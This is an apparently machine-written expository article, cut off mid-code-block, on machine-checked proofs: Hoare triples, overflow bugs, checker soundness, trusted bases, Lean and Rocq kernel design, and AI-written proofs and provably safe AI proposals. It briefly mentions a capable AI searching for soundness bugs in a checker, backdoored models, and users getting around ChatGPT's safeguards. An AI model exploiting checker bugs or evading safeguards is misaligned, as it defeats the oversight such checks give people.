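# Lean, Rocq, Verus and Z3 as the trusted base for machine-checked software proofs

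## Programs, specifications and machine-checked proofs

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a program does what it should. The program's author also supplies a specification, a formal statement of what the program must do, and a proof that the program meets it on every input. A computer then checks the proof. Lean and Rocq are proof assistants, in which people write proofs with some automatic help and the software checks every step. Z3 is an automatic solver that searches for a way to make a logical formula true. Verus verifies Rust programs and uses Z3 for most of the reasoning. Increasingly, AI systems write both the code and the proof.

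All four tools are programs, and programs have bugs. Anyone who relies on a verified program therefore also relies on the checker, which is the program that decides whether to accept a proof, and on several other things. The people who build and use these tools disagree about what it is best to rely on.

### Tests and specifications

Programmers usually gain confidence in a program by testing it on chosen inputs. The Verus blog gives an example of how testing can miss a mistake. A function is supposed to return the larger of two numbers, but its author has swapped two branches, so it returns the smaller. A test with the inputs 4 and 4 passes, and the mistake shows up only if the programmer thinks of trying unequal numbers, such as 4 and 3.

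The alternative is to write down the property itself. The result must equal one of the two inputs, and it must be at least as large as both. Given that specification, Verus checks every possible case without running the function. Specifications for larger tasks also describe properties of the result. Chris Hawblitzel, one of the developers of Verus, gave the example of sorting on Microsoft Research's podcast *Abstracts* (2024), where the output must be a rearrangement of the original list and must be in order.

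A verified program thus has three parts. *ALGOVERI* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how well AI models write verified code, calls them the implementation, the specification and the proof artifacts. The implementation is the code that runs, and the proof artifacts are used only to check that it meets the specification. Their form depends on the tool. *ALGOVERI* gives Verus and Lean versions of a routine that searches a sorted list for the first entry at least as large as a target. The Verus version is an ordinary loop with annotations, some of them ghost code (code written only for the proof and removed before the program runs), and Z3 fills in the remaining reasoning. The Lean version is a recursive function that returns a position together with a proof that it is the right one.

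### Hoare triples

The usual notation for such claims is more than fifty years old. Leroy (2021), in *How can we reason about software?*, starts the history with three papers, by Alan Turing in 1949, Robert Floyd in 1967 and C. A. R. Hoare in 1969. Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), wrote P {Q} R for a program Q with a condition on either side. Later authors moved the braces and changed the letters, and the Hoare triple now has the form

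`{P} C {Q}`

The Hoare triple {P} C {Q} means that if the precondition P is true before the program C starts, and C finishes, then the postcondition Q is true afterwards. In Verus, programmers write the precondition after `requires` and the postcondition after `ensures`.

Hoare's example was division by repeated subtraction. To divide x by y, the program sets a remainder r to x and a quotient q to 0, then subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q as long as y ≤ r. The postcondition is that x = r + y × q and r < y. The equation holds at the start, when r is x and q is 0, and each pass through the loop preserves it, since r falls by y while y × q rises by y. A statement that every pass preserves is called a loop invariant. The loop stops only when y ≤ r is false, which gives r < y. Hoare's full proof took twelve lines for a one-line program, and he called it "excessively tedious", which is a good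 reason to have a machine do the checking.

Because of the words "and C finishes", a triple is a claim only about runs that end. If y is 0, Hoare's loop subtracts nothing and runs forever, yet the triple is still true. Hoare pointed out that his rules gave no way to prove that a program stops. Present tools do, and in the Verus search routine, for instance, the programmer specifies that the length of the stretch still to search must shrink on every pass.

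### The midpoint of two numbers

Suppose a function takes two 8-bit numbers (whole numbers from 0 to 255), lo and hi, and returns a number r midway between them. Many search routines need this step to halve the range they are searching. The precondition is lo ≤ hi and the postcondition is lo ≤ r ≤ hi.

The obvious program computes (lo + hi)/2 and drops any fraction. If lo = 200 and hi = 250, the sum is 450, which does not fit into 8 bits. On a machine whose arithmetic wraps, so that 0 follows 255, the stored sum is 450 − 256 = 194. Half of that is 97, which is below lo, so the program violates its specification. The formula lo + (hi − lo)/2 avoids this overflow and gives 200 + 50/2 = 225.

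Every pair whose sum exceeds 255 gives a wrong answer, which is 16,384 of the 32,896 pairs that the precondition allows. A programmer who tests only with numbers below 128 will never see the failure. A computer can try all the allowed pairs of 8-bit numbers, but there are about 1.7 × 10³⁸ pairs of 64-bit numbers, too many to test.

A proof that the second formula is right works for any size of number. Hoare's rule for assignment is to take the postcondition, put the expression in place of the variable, and require the result to be true beforehand. For the midpoint function this leaves one formula to prove:

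`if lo ≤ hi, then lo ≤ lo + (hi − lo)/2 ≤ hi`

Since lo ≤ hi, the difference hi − lo lies between 0 and 255 and does not wrap. Half of it, rounded down, lies between 0 and hi − lo. Adding that half to lo therefore gives a result between lo and hi, and since hi fits into 8 bits, the addition does not wrap either. The argument holds for every such pair because it does not depend on particular values of lo and hi. A formula like this one, whose truth implies that the program meets its specification, is called a verification condition.

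The same method applied to (lo + hi)/2 gives a formula that is true of ordinary integers but false of 8-bit numbers that wrap, so the result depends on which arithmetic the proof assumes. Hoare anticipated this and listed three things a machine might do when a sum is too large. It might wrap the sum. It might return the largest number it can hold, in which case 200 + 250 gives 255 and the midpoint comes out as 127, which is still wrong. Or it might halt the program without a result, in which case the triple for (lo + hi)/2 is true because no run that overflows finishes.

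Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, reported that a search routine in Jon Bentley's *Programming Pearls* contained this bug, although Bentley had proved the routine correct and then tested it. Bloch's own version, in Java's standard library, had the same faulty line for about nine years before it broke someone's program. The error appears only in arrays with roughly a billion or more elements. Bentley had described the line as setting a variable to the average of two others, which is true for mathematical integers.

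Bloch concluded that a program must be tested even if it has been proved correct, which seems right for proofs on paper. The case also supports checking proofs by machine, provided the statement being proved describes the computer's real arithmetic. A correct checker would then have rejected the argument, whereas a checker told to assume unlimited integers would have accepted it. In 2008 Bloch added a note that his first fix for C had relied on behaviour that the C standard leaves undefined.

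### Soundness and the proof of False

A checker is sound if it never accepts a proof of a false statement. A soundness bug is a mistake that makes it accept one, and in a proof assistant a single such bug can be enough to prove any statement.

Logicians write False for a statement that cannot be true, such as 0 = 1. If a checker accepts a proof of False, then any statement can be proved. Multiplying both sides of 0 = 1 by 128 and adding 97 gives 97 = 225, so the wrong midpoint in the example above equals the right one. The general argument uses only logic. Suppose the checker has accepted both a statement A and its opposite, not-A, and let B be any statement. From A it follows that A or B is true. But not-A rules out A, so B must be true. B could be the claim that (lo + hi)/2 never leaves the range from lo to hi, or the opposite claim.

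Bugs of this kind occur. The release notes for Rocq 9.1 (2025) begin with a fix for "incorrect guard checking leading to inconsistencies". Guard checking tests that a recursive definition eventually stops, and an inconsistency is a way to prove False. Such a bug weakens the inference from "the checker accepted this" to "this is true". It does not make theorems already proved in Rocq false, and someone writing a proof in good faith is unlikely to rely on it by accident.

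Verus in effect uses Z3 to check whether any input breaks the specification. A soundness bug could make Z3 report that no such input exists when 200 and 250 break the specification. Failing to verify a correct program is much less serious. A solver may run forever or return "unknown" on such a program, as Zhao and colleagues note. This wastes the programmer's time but doesn't lead them to believe anything false.

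### The trusted base

The trusted base of a verified claim, also called the trusted computing base or TCB, is everything that must work correctly for the claim to be true. Lattuada, Hance and colleagues (2024) write in *Verus* that "any verification result is limited by its TCB". They list their own: Verus itself, the solvers it uses, the Rust compiler, and the specifications that state what the program as a whole must do. If the compiler, which turns Rust into machine instructions, translated lo + (hi − lo)/2 wrongly, the running program would be wrong even though the theorem about the formula was still true. According to the Verus guide, the Verus developers do not currently intend to verify either the verifier or the compiler.

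Lean's reference manual describes a series of increasingly strict checks for a proof. Even after the strictest check, the reader must still assume that Lean's logic is sound, that its kernel (the small part that checks finished proofs) implements the logic correctly, and that the theorem is stated correctly. The reader must also trust a few supporting tools. Ordinary proofs don't require trust in a compiler, because the guarantee concerns the theorem, but anyone who compiles and runs a Lean program depends on a compiler too. The manual also distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof, which a machine can settle, from what the theorem means.

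Neither list includes the proof or its author. A sound checker rejects a faulty proof no matter who wrote it, so a proof from a stranger or an AI system can be as trustworthy as one from an expert.

### Four tools and their origins

Lean's tutorial, *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, describes two ways a computer can help with a proof. It can find a proof or verify an existing one. Verifying is usually much easier, just as checking that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes one multiplication, while finding the factors of 8,633 takes a search. A program that checks a finished proof compares each step with a fixed set of rules. Searching for a proof in reasonable time requires shortcuts and guesses, which make the program large and hard to inspect. According to the tutorial, automated systems are designed for power and efficiency, often without guaranteed soundness.

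Rocq is the oldest of the four. Thierry Coquand and Gérard Huet began it in 1984 at INRIA, the French national institute for computer science, in Rocquencourt. Christine Paulin made a major extension to its logic in 1991, according to Rocq's history page. A proof checker was the core of the system from the first version. The system was called Coq for most of its history, and the developers completed the renaming with Rocq 9.0 (2025).

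Z3 is a search tool called an SMT solver, which decides whether a formula about things such as numbers, arrays and bit strings can be made true. Nikolaj Bjørner and Leonardo de Moura started work on it in 2006, with program verification as one of two intended uses, as they recall in Microsoft Research's *The inner magic behind the Z3 theorem prover*. It has been open source since March 2015.

De Moura went on to start Lean in 2013, also at Microsoft Research. In his talk *The Making of Lean* (de Moura, 2025), he said the aim was to merge interactive and automated proving, and quoted his 2013 explanation of the name, which was that he wanted something smaller and simpler than Z3. The current version, Lean 4, which he announced in 2021, is both a programming language and a proof assistant, so a user can write a program and prove things about it in one place.

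Verus is the newest of the four tools. The first *Verus* paper (Lattuada, Hance et al., 2023) presented it as a way for Rust programmers to write specifications and proofs in Rust itself. Universities and industrial laboratories, including Carnegie Mellon, ETH Zurich, VMware Research and Microsoft Research, developed it together for low-level software such as operating systems and storage. Verus translates the program and its specification into verification conditions, which Z3 then tries to prove.

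## The case for trusting the checker instead of the AI

People who disagree about kernels and solvers mostly agree on why AI-written work should go through a checker. Checking a proof is easier than finding one. A checker gives the same verdict every time, and people can inspect how it works, while a language model offers neither assurance. The verdict depends on the proof, not on who wrote it. AI systems also produce work faster than people can review it. It is therefore better to require a proof from the AI and trust the program that checks it.

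### Finding a proof and checking it

A formal proof is a string of symbols, and the number of possible strings grows exponentially with length. Even with two choices per symbol, there are about 10³⁰ strings of length 100. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) therefore treats proving as a search problem. A good intermediate statement makes the search much easier by splitting the proof in two, because two proofs of length 50 have only about 2 × 10¹⁵ candidates in total. Checking a proof requires no search. The paper's example is Metamath, an older proof system whose verifier is 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the proof's length.

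A checker can remove the need to trust the AI only if the proof is formal. Andrew Wiles presented a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* recounts that several mathematicians had been checking it for two months when a reviewer's question exposed a gap, which took Wiles about a year to repair. Before a machine can check such a proof, someone must write out every step that a human reader would skip. The de Bruijn factor is the ratio of the formal proof's length to the original's. Lance Fortnow, on the blog Computational Complexity (2026), suspects that it is very large in theoretical computer science, which would explain why people had formalized so few of that field's theorems in Lean. AI systems can now write out the missing steps, so the extra work matters much less than it did.

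### Comparing a checker with a language model

Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* addresses the worry that using one computer to check another is circular. It argues that the two programs are very different, since AI models are "fuzzy and statistical" and Lean's proof checker is "hyper-literal". A language model can answer the same question differently on different runs, and even someone who has all its internal numbers cannot tell from them what it will do. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) mentions an extreme case in which someone has planted a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to find without knowing its trigger.

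A kernel is small enough for a programmer to study, and people have reimplemented Lean's in several programming languages. This argument for trusting the checker applies less well to Z3, which is a search program. A deterministic checker can still have a bug, and it will then repeat the same mistake every time.

Before AI systems wrote proofs, mathematicians already relied on proof checkers, which work the same way whoever wrote the proof. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), the mathematician who designed the plan for a project to formalize the prime number theorem recalls that software engineers with a few free hours at the weekend volunteered to prove single steps. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that a machine can validate a proof even if the AI that wrote it doesn't share human goals. The checker must then be more reliable, because a capable AI might search for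 a soundness bug.

Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that OpenAI released about 700 mathematical results at once in October 2026. Anthropic argues that formal proof may be the only feasible way for mathematicians to keep up with this volume. Anthropic sells the systems that produce such results, but Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who started a human effort to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem in 2024, also describes checking AI-written mathematics by hand as extremely laborious.

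### What an accepted proof establishes

A sound checker lets people use a theorem without trusting its author, but the theorem may not be the one they wanted. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that an author can easily write a complicated statement, name it `TheRiemannHypothesis` and prove it, even though it is not the Riemann hypothesis. Lean also lets an author redefine the whole numbers or the operations on them, so that a theorem looks like Fermat's but means something else.

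In *Lean*, a talk given in May, de Moura (2026) described how a general-purpose AI converted the compression library zlib from C to Lean and proved that decompressing the compressed data gives back the original, at every compression level, for any data smaller than 1 GiB. This guarantee is valuable, but it doesn't require the compressed data to be any smaller, so a compressor and decompressor that both returned their input unchanged would also satisfy it.

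### The Riemann hypothesis and Fermat's Last Theorem

The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, concerns the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof found with the company's Claude model. He published it as a Lean library of about 17 million lines, without a conventional paper. Reading the library at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take about twenty months. According to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, Alpöge wrote that "The Lean is full of garbage obviously, but compiles".

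The next day, the Lean Focused Research Organization, the nonprofit that develops Lean, issued a joint statement with the Mathlib Initiative, which works on Lean's main mathematics library. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes them as having "full confidence" in the proof and certifying both the proof and the statement it proves. They had run Lean's kernel and several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proved never to accept an incorrect proof. The checkers worked on an inert export, which kept them away from any malicious code in the original files. Two other tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

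The case also shows how much longer finding a proof can take than checking it. Alpöge's search took about six weeks, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), while two of the independent checkers accepted the result in about 28 minutes and about 3 minutes, not counting the time to compile the 175,187 source files. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, mathematicians also learned of a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. He had shared his work with colleagues months earlier, and mathematicians are still working through it.

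According to Understanding AI, Alpöge's proof could be wrong only if all the checkers have unnoticed bugs. Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis could also be wrong, but it is short enough for mathematicians to read, and Alpöge did not write it to suit his proof.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, has not decided whether to award the prize. Its rules require publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians, and its president says they date from "a pre-AI era". James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, was delighted by the solution but called its AI origin "slightly unsatisfying". A checker cannot help with another problem he pointed out, which is that nobody yet fully understands the proof.

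Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, from September 2026, required less trust because mathematicians had accepted the theorem since the 1990s. Dozens of Claude agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, with occasional instructions from one researcher. The result is more than five times the size of Mathlib, and about 7% of its non-boilerplate lines come from failed early attempts. None of this affects whether the proof passes Lean's checker. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and a comparison tool confirmed that its theorem matches Mathlib's version. Buzzard concluded that AI-written formal proofs are now robust enough for others to build on.

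Checking a proof's axioms is worthwhile. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the security firm Trail of Bits used a bug outside Lean's kernel, since fixed, to make a bogus proof of the theorem look checked, but the list of axioms included an extra one.

### From mathematics to software

Several companies that began with mathematics now want to verify software. Axiom Math, a year-old firm with about 20 employees, raised $200 million in March 2026 at a valuation of $1.6 billion, according to The Indian Express' *AI writes buggy code. A Silicon Valley startup wants to fix it* (2026). Its rival Harmonic was valued at $1.45 billion the previous fall. Axiom says its system, which learned from mathematical proofs, also scored well on a standard test of code verification. The New York Times reporter Cade Metz lists Logical Intelligence, Anthropic, OpenAI and a new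 company called &Truth among those using Lean to verify code. The Lean FRO timeline for July 2026 also records the organization's largest donation so far, from Amazon's automated reasoning group, and a Microsoft Research report on using Lean to verify production algorithms in SymCrypt, a cryptographic library.

Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, describe how their company, Runtime Verification, verifies cryptographic code written in Rust. Existing tools translate the code into Lean, and libraries of formal definitions supply the mathematics it should implement. AI provers from Harmonic and Logical Intelligence then write the proofs, and Lean's kernel checks every one, so, they write, AI output "cannot compromise soundness". This is true of the provers but not of the translation tools, because the kernel checks only proofs about the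 Lean version, not whether that version behaves like the Rust original.

Syme (2026) reports that the AI agents in GitHub's Lean Squad studied three existing codebases, wrote specifications and proved theorems about them with almost no human labour, and found real bugs in a drone autopilot. Such bugs are useful to find whoever wrote the specification, but a successful proof is harder to interpret, because the kernel checks the proof but not whether an AI-written specification states the right requirements.

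The need to write a specification is also the main reason software is harder to verify than mathematics. Metz points out that someone must define how an application should behave before an AI can prove anything about it, and that designers cannot foresee everything that will go wrong in use. Bogdan Vasilescu, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, told The Indian Express that it is not always possible to specify what correct code means. This objection is strongest for software such as social media services. Compression and cryptography have much clearer definitions of success, and much of the early work is on such programs.

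### Proposals for provably safe AI

Some AI safety researchers want to apply the argument to AI systems themselves. Tegmark and Omohundro propose that powerful AI be deployed only as proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis. Proof-carrying code comes with a machine-checkable proof that running it will satisfy a specification. AI would discover useful knowledge and algorithms, then turn them into proof-carrying code. Tegmark and Omohundro write that "AI is allowed to write the code and proof, but not the proof-checker." Hardware built to a global standard would run only proof-carrying code, and people would keep control of the specification, with help from AI.

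Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro would extend proof checking to physical devices with "provable contracts", secure hardware that checks an action against a formal specification before allowing it. A DNA synthesis machine, for example, would not operate without a proof of safety. They expect that the deployed programs will generally not be neural networks, which look too messy to verify, so other AI tools would have to extract what the networks have learned and rewrite it as ordinary code.

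Tegmark and Omohundro call this the only path to controllable AI. They base the claim partly on Gödel's completeness theorem, which guarantees a proof for any statement true in all models. They reason that because computers have finitely many states, any safety property without a proof can be violated, and a sufficiently powerful AI may find out how. Even if they are right, a proof can exist but be far too long for anyone to find, so failing to find one doesn't show that a system is unsafe.

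Dalrymple and colleagues, whose seventeen authors include both Tegmark and Omohundro as well as Clark Barrett, a co-founder of &Truth, describe a broader family of approaches under the name guaranteed safe AI. It has three components:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the outside world.
- The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
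- The verifier provides an auditable certificate that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

The guarantee could be an upper limit on the probability of harm rather than an absolute assurance. The world model is needed because a specification of a program's inputs and outputs covers only what the program returns, for example that a midpoint must lie between lo and hi. Harm depends on what happens afterwards, so proving that no one will be harmed requires a description of the world that the output affects.

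One argument is that testing alone cannot support such guarantees, since testers may miss serious failures. For example, users got around ChatGPT's safety measures within a day of its release, after months of evaluation.

### Whether the world can be modelled

The main objection is that the physical world is too complicated for a proof about a model of it to mean much. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), doubted that provably safe AI was feasible. He argued that a proof based on current physics might lose its relevance when physicists revised their theories, and that a system one could prove safe in advance would probably need an infeasible amount of computing power.

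Dalrymple and colleagues reply that current physical theories are accurate enough within known limits, and that a specification can require the system to stay within those limits. They concede that physics is not enough. For example, whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical laws alone.

They answer the broader charge of complexity by saying that a world model should include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This is an honest way to state a guarantee, but the guarantee weakens quickly as n grows. If ε is one in a thousand, it is about 90% for 100 steps and only 37% for 1,000. Someone must also justify the value of ε with evidence about the world, which no proof checker can supply.

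The authors also argue that sufficiently accurate models must be possible, because an AI that can carry out complicated dangerous plans must itself be able to predict the world well. This seems to me the weakest of their replies. An attacker needs to predict only how one working plan will unfold, whereas a safety proof has to cover everything the system might do. People may also be unable to understand an accurate model. The authors acknowledge this tension for human behaviour, and suggest requiring the proof to hold for a set of possible behaviours instead of predicting a single one.

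Finally, they reply that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but it doesn't show that the resulting guarantee would be strong enough to rely on.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which employed Dalrymple when the paper appeared, has funded work on these ideas through its Safeguarded AI programme. In 2025 it cancelled a plan to give one team tens of millions to develop specialised AI for the programme. The agency said it now expected general progress in frontier models to achieve the same technical aims. It chose instead to broaden its tools for writing world models, specifications and proofs. The mathematical results of 2026 support its forecast about proof-writing, but they provide little evidence about world models, because proving a theorem about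 prime numbers doesn't require one.

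## How Lean and Rocq reduce trust to a small kernel

Lean and Rocq keep their trusted base small by using a small kernel to check every step of a proof. The large programs that find the proof and write it out in full do not need to be trusted. Advocates of this design argue that the rest of the proof assistant hardly matters, because a bug outside the kernel cannot turn a false statement into a theorem.

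### The de Bruijn criterion and the LCF design

*The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (Paulson, 2022) compares two ways to build such a system. Lawrence Paulson created Isabelle, a proof assistant that follows the LCF design.

A proof assistant satisfies the de Bruijn criterion if a small independent program can check its proofs. The criterion is named after the mathematician N. G. de Bruijn, who designed one of the first languages for machine-checked proofs in the late 1960s. To satisfy it, a proof assistant must store each low-level proof in full, which in Lean and Rocq means storing the proof term. The checker does not use the script that the user typed. Someone who distrusts the proof assistant can write their own checker, and then needs to trust only that checker and the logic.

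By 1972, stored proofs were filling the memory of the computer that ran Stanford LCF, Robin Milner's first proof assistant. The computer could address little more than 1 MB and served dozens of researchers. In the next version, Edinburgh LCF, Milner kept the theorems and threw away the proofs. He made "theorem" a protected data type in the programming language, so that only a few functions, the kernel, could create a theorem. Each function implements one axiom or rule of inference. For example, one takes the theorem "A implies B" and the theorem A, and returns the theorem B. Other code can call these functions in any order but can't make a theorem any other way. However, the system leaves no proof for an outsider to check, so a sceptic has to trust the kernel that ran.

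Lean and Rocq keep their proofs and satisfy the de Bruijn criterion. Paulson thinks the criterion's advocates "betray a feeling of moral superiority", even though Rocq users rely on many tricks to keep their proof objects small. He also wants people to be able to read proof scripts, because a readable proof can expose a wrong definition, and because a mathematician who distrusts computers won't be reassured whether or not the system keeps its proofs. Readability is harder to demand of an AI-written library with millions of lines.

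### Propositions as types

Rocq and Lean use essentially the same logic, the calculus of inductive constructions, which *50 years of proof assistants* traces to the addition of inductive definitions to an earlier calculus. A statement is a type, and a proof of it is a value of that type. A proof of "A and B" is a pair containing a proof of each. A proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B, and a proof of "for every n, P(n)" is a function that takes a number n and returns a proof of P(n). False is a type with no values. Checking a proof is therefore type checking, which is also how a compiler rejects a program that adds a number to a piece of text.

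The language is small. *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro's paper about a second Lean checker written in Lean itself, describes it with six kinds of expression: variables, constants, functions, applications of a function to an argument, "for all" types (which include ordinary function types), and universes (the types of types).

The statement "A and B implies B and A" has this proof term:

`fun (h : A ∧ B) => And.intro (And.right h) (And.left h)`

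The function takes a proof h of A ∧ B, separates its two halves and joins them in the opposite order. The kernel works out the type of the whole term from the types of its parts:

1. The function declares that h has type A ∧ B.
2. `And.right` turns a proof of X ∧ Y into a proof of Y, for any X and Y. Here X is A and Y is B, so `And.right h` has type B.
3. `And.left` turns a proof of X ∧ Y into a proof of X, so `And.left h` has type A.
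4. `And.intro` takes a proof of X and a proof of Y and returns a proof of X ∧ Y. Its arguments here have types B and A, so the result has type B ∧ A.
5. A function from A ∧ B to B ∧ A has type A ∧ B → B ∧ A.
6. The kernel compares this type with the stated theorem. They match, and it accepts the proof.

If the author had forgotten to swap the halves, step 4 would have given A ∧ B and the comparison in step 6 would have failed.

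### Proof by computation

The comparison in step 6 is not always so simple, because two types can look different and still agree after some calculation. Take 2 + 2 = 4. Lean builds the natural numbers from 0 and a successor function, `succ`, which adds one. Its definition of addition has two rules: n + 0 is n, and n + succ m is succ (n + m). The proof of 2 + 2 = 4 is just `rfl`, short for reflexivity, the principle that everything equals itself. Applied to 4, it has type 4 = 4. To accept it as a proof of 2 + 2 = 4, the kernel has to establish that 2 + 2 and 4 are the same number, so it calculates:

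```
2 + succ (succ 0)
succ (2 + succ 0)
succ (succ (2 + 0))
succ (succ 2)
```

The last line is 4, so the kernel accepts the proof. For 2 + 2 = 5, the two sides reduce to different numbers, 4 and 5, so the kernel rejects `rfl`.

Expressions that agree in this way are definitionally equal, and the kernel lets either one stand in for the other. If a term has type α, and α is definitionally equal to β, then the term also has type β. The main rules have Greek names:

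- Beta puts an argument into a function, so (fun x => x + 1) 3 becomes 3 + 1.
- Delta replaces a name with its definition.
- Iota applies the rule for a particular constructor, as each step of the addition did.
- Eta treats f and fun x => f x as the same function.

Many true equations are not definitional. Addition is defined by recursion on the second number, so for an unknown n, n + 0 reduces to n, but 0 + n does not reduce because n could be either 0 or a successor. Proving that 0 + n = n therefore requires induction.

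Computation also makes checking less predictable than in Metamath, whose verifier takes time proportional to the proof's length. A one-word proof such as `rfl` can require the kernel to do an enormous calculation. In *What is the subject reduction debate?* (Rute, 2022), a discussion on the Lean community's forum, Mario Carneiro called the worst-case checking time in such logics the fastest-growing computable function he knew how to describe. Lean speeds up ordinary arithmetic with built-in routines for natural numbers. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to writing a checker, notes that anyone who uses such routines probably also has to trust a library for large-number arithmetic.

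### Why Type cannot contain itself

The number 4 has type Nat, and Nat has type Type. If Type had type Type, a version of Russell's paradox would make the logic inconsistent. Jean-Yves Girard showed this inconsistency in 1972.

If Type contained itself, we could prove False using a type of collections called Coll. Each collection is built from a type I and a function that assigns a collection to each value of I, and the assigned collections are its members. Coll would be one of the types available as I, and so would the part of Coll made up of collections that are not members of themselves. Using that part as I would give a collection R whose members are exactly the collections that are not members of themselves. R would then be a member of itself if and only if it wasn't, which is a contradiction.

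Lean and Rocq avoid this with an infinite hierarchy of universes. Nat has type Type 0, Type 0 has type Type 1, and so on. A collection can contain any type from Type 0, so Coll belongs to Type 1 and cannot serve as its own I. The kernel calculates these levels for every definition and rejects the construction of R.

Propositions belong to Prop, the lowest universe in the hierarchy. Prop has a looser rule than the universes above it, because a statement about all propositions, or about all types at some level, is still a proposition. Without other restrictions, this rule could make the logic inconsistent, so the kernels limit how a function can turn proofs into data.

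### Inductive types and positivity

Most types in Lean and Rocq are inductive, which means they are defined by listing the ways to construct a value. The natural numbers have two constructors, 0 and `succ`. *The Secret Life of Inductive Types* explains that Lean's kernel uses the type and its constructors to derive a recursor, the rule for using values of the type. For the natural numbers, the recursor takes a result for 0 and a method for getting the result for n + 1 from the result for n, and returns a result for every number. This is recursion when the results are numbers and mathematical induction when they are proofs.

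Some lists of constructors have to be illegal. Consider this one:

`inductive Bad where | mk : (Bad → False) → Bad`

A value of type Bad would contain a function from Bad to False. We could then define a function g that takes any value b of type Bad, extracts the function inside it, and applies that function to b. The result is a proof of False, so g is also a function from Bad to False. That makes `mk g` a value of type Bad, and applying g to `mk g` proves False. Nothing in this argument calls itself, so a check for endless recursion would miss it. The kernels rule out such types by enforcing a positivity condition. A constructor may take a value of the new type as an argument, or a function that returns one, but not a function that accepts one as input.

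Lean's kernel also allows nested types, such as a tree whose node holds a list of trees. To check one, it temporarily replaces the list type with a special-purpose copy and treats the two types as if they were defined together. This step is one of the more complicated parts of the kernel.

### Recursion and modules

A function that never finishes can also be used to prove anything. If a kernel accepted a function `loop` from numbers to False, defined as `loop n := loop n`, then `loop 0` would be a proof of False, from which every statement follows.

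Rocq's kernel language contains recursive functions, and the guard checker decides which ones are safe. It looks for an argument that shrinks, meaning each recursive call receives a piece of the original value. For example, a function on succ m may call itself on m. Programmers write recursion in many ways, so the checker has to recognise many safe patterns without accepting an unsafe one. The Rocq 9.1 release notes list three inconsistencies in the guard checker, which involved arguments other than the shrinking one, nested pattern matches, and reduction across a recursive function.

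Lean's kernel has recursors but no recursive functions. When a user writes a recursive definition, the elaborator translates it into one that uses recursors, and the kernel checks the result. Bugs in Lean's termination checker therefore don't endanger soundness, because a bad translation gives either a term that the kernel rejects or a valid function that differs from the one the user wrote. The drawback is that the kernel has to derive a correct recursor for every inductive type, including nested ones.

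The Rocq kernel also checks modules, which are groups of definitions with a stated interface. For example, a library of sorted sets can take any module that supplies a type and an ordering, and the kernel checks that the module matches the interface. Lean's kernel has no equivalent, so its users pass the type and the ordering as ordinary arguments, which the kernel can check without extra rules.

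### Proof irrelevance and quotients

Lean's kernel treats any two proofs of the same proposition as definitionally equal. Mathematicians usually reason this way, since a function that requires proof of a nonzero input should return the same answer whichever proof it receives. Rocq's ordinary Prop lacks this rule, but its separate universe SProp has it.

Proof irrelevance is one reason to restrict the use of proofs as data. Suppose a function took a proof of "A or B" and returned 0 if it proved A and 1 if it proved B. If A and B were both true, proof irrelevance would make the two proofs equal, so 0 would equal 1. Lean's kernel rejects such a function. It makes exceptions for a few propositions whose proofs involve no such choice, including the statement that a recursion ends.

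One of those exceptions makes definitional equality, as the kernel computes it, non-transitive, a problem that Rute's discussion examined at length. Carneiro gave the example of a function f that returns 1 and recurses on a proof h that the recursion will end. If the kernel receives that proof in an unfolded form, it can compute that f equals 1. It also accepts that f with the unfolded proof equals f with h, because of proof irrelevance. But it rejects the claim that f with h equals 1, because h is an unknown variable and the computation gets stuck. Carneiro distinguishes the kernel's version of definitional equality from an ideal version, which is transitive but cannot be decided in every case by any program.

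This failure can make the kernel reject a valid proof, but not accept an invalid one. Some Coq developers still dislike it because replacing part of a valid term with something equal can produce a term that fails to check. One of them, Pierre-Marie Pédrot, called such failures virtually impossible to debug, but acknowledged that Coq had a similar problem with infinite data structures. Kevin Buzzard replied that Lean had nonetheless become very practical for hard mathematics.

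Lean's kernel also supports quotients, which turn an equivalence into an equality. For example, fractions can be defined as pairs of whole numbers, with (1, 2) and (2, 4) declared equivalent. The quotient makes these pairs equal, and defining a function on it requires a proof that equivalent pairs give the same result. Lean also uses quotients to prove that two functions are equal if they agree on every input. Rocq's kernel has no such construction. Its users usually keep the original pairs and prove separately that each operation respects the equivalence, which is more work for them but requires fewer kernel rules.

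### From source text to the kernel

A user rarely writes a proof term by hand. The swap theorem might look like this in a Lean file:

```
theorem and_swap (A B : Prop) : A ∧ B → B ∧ A := by
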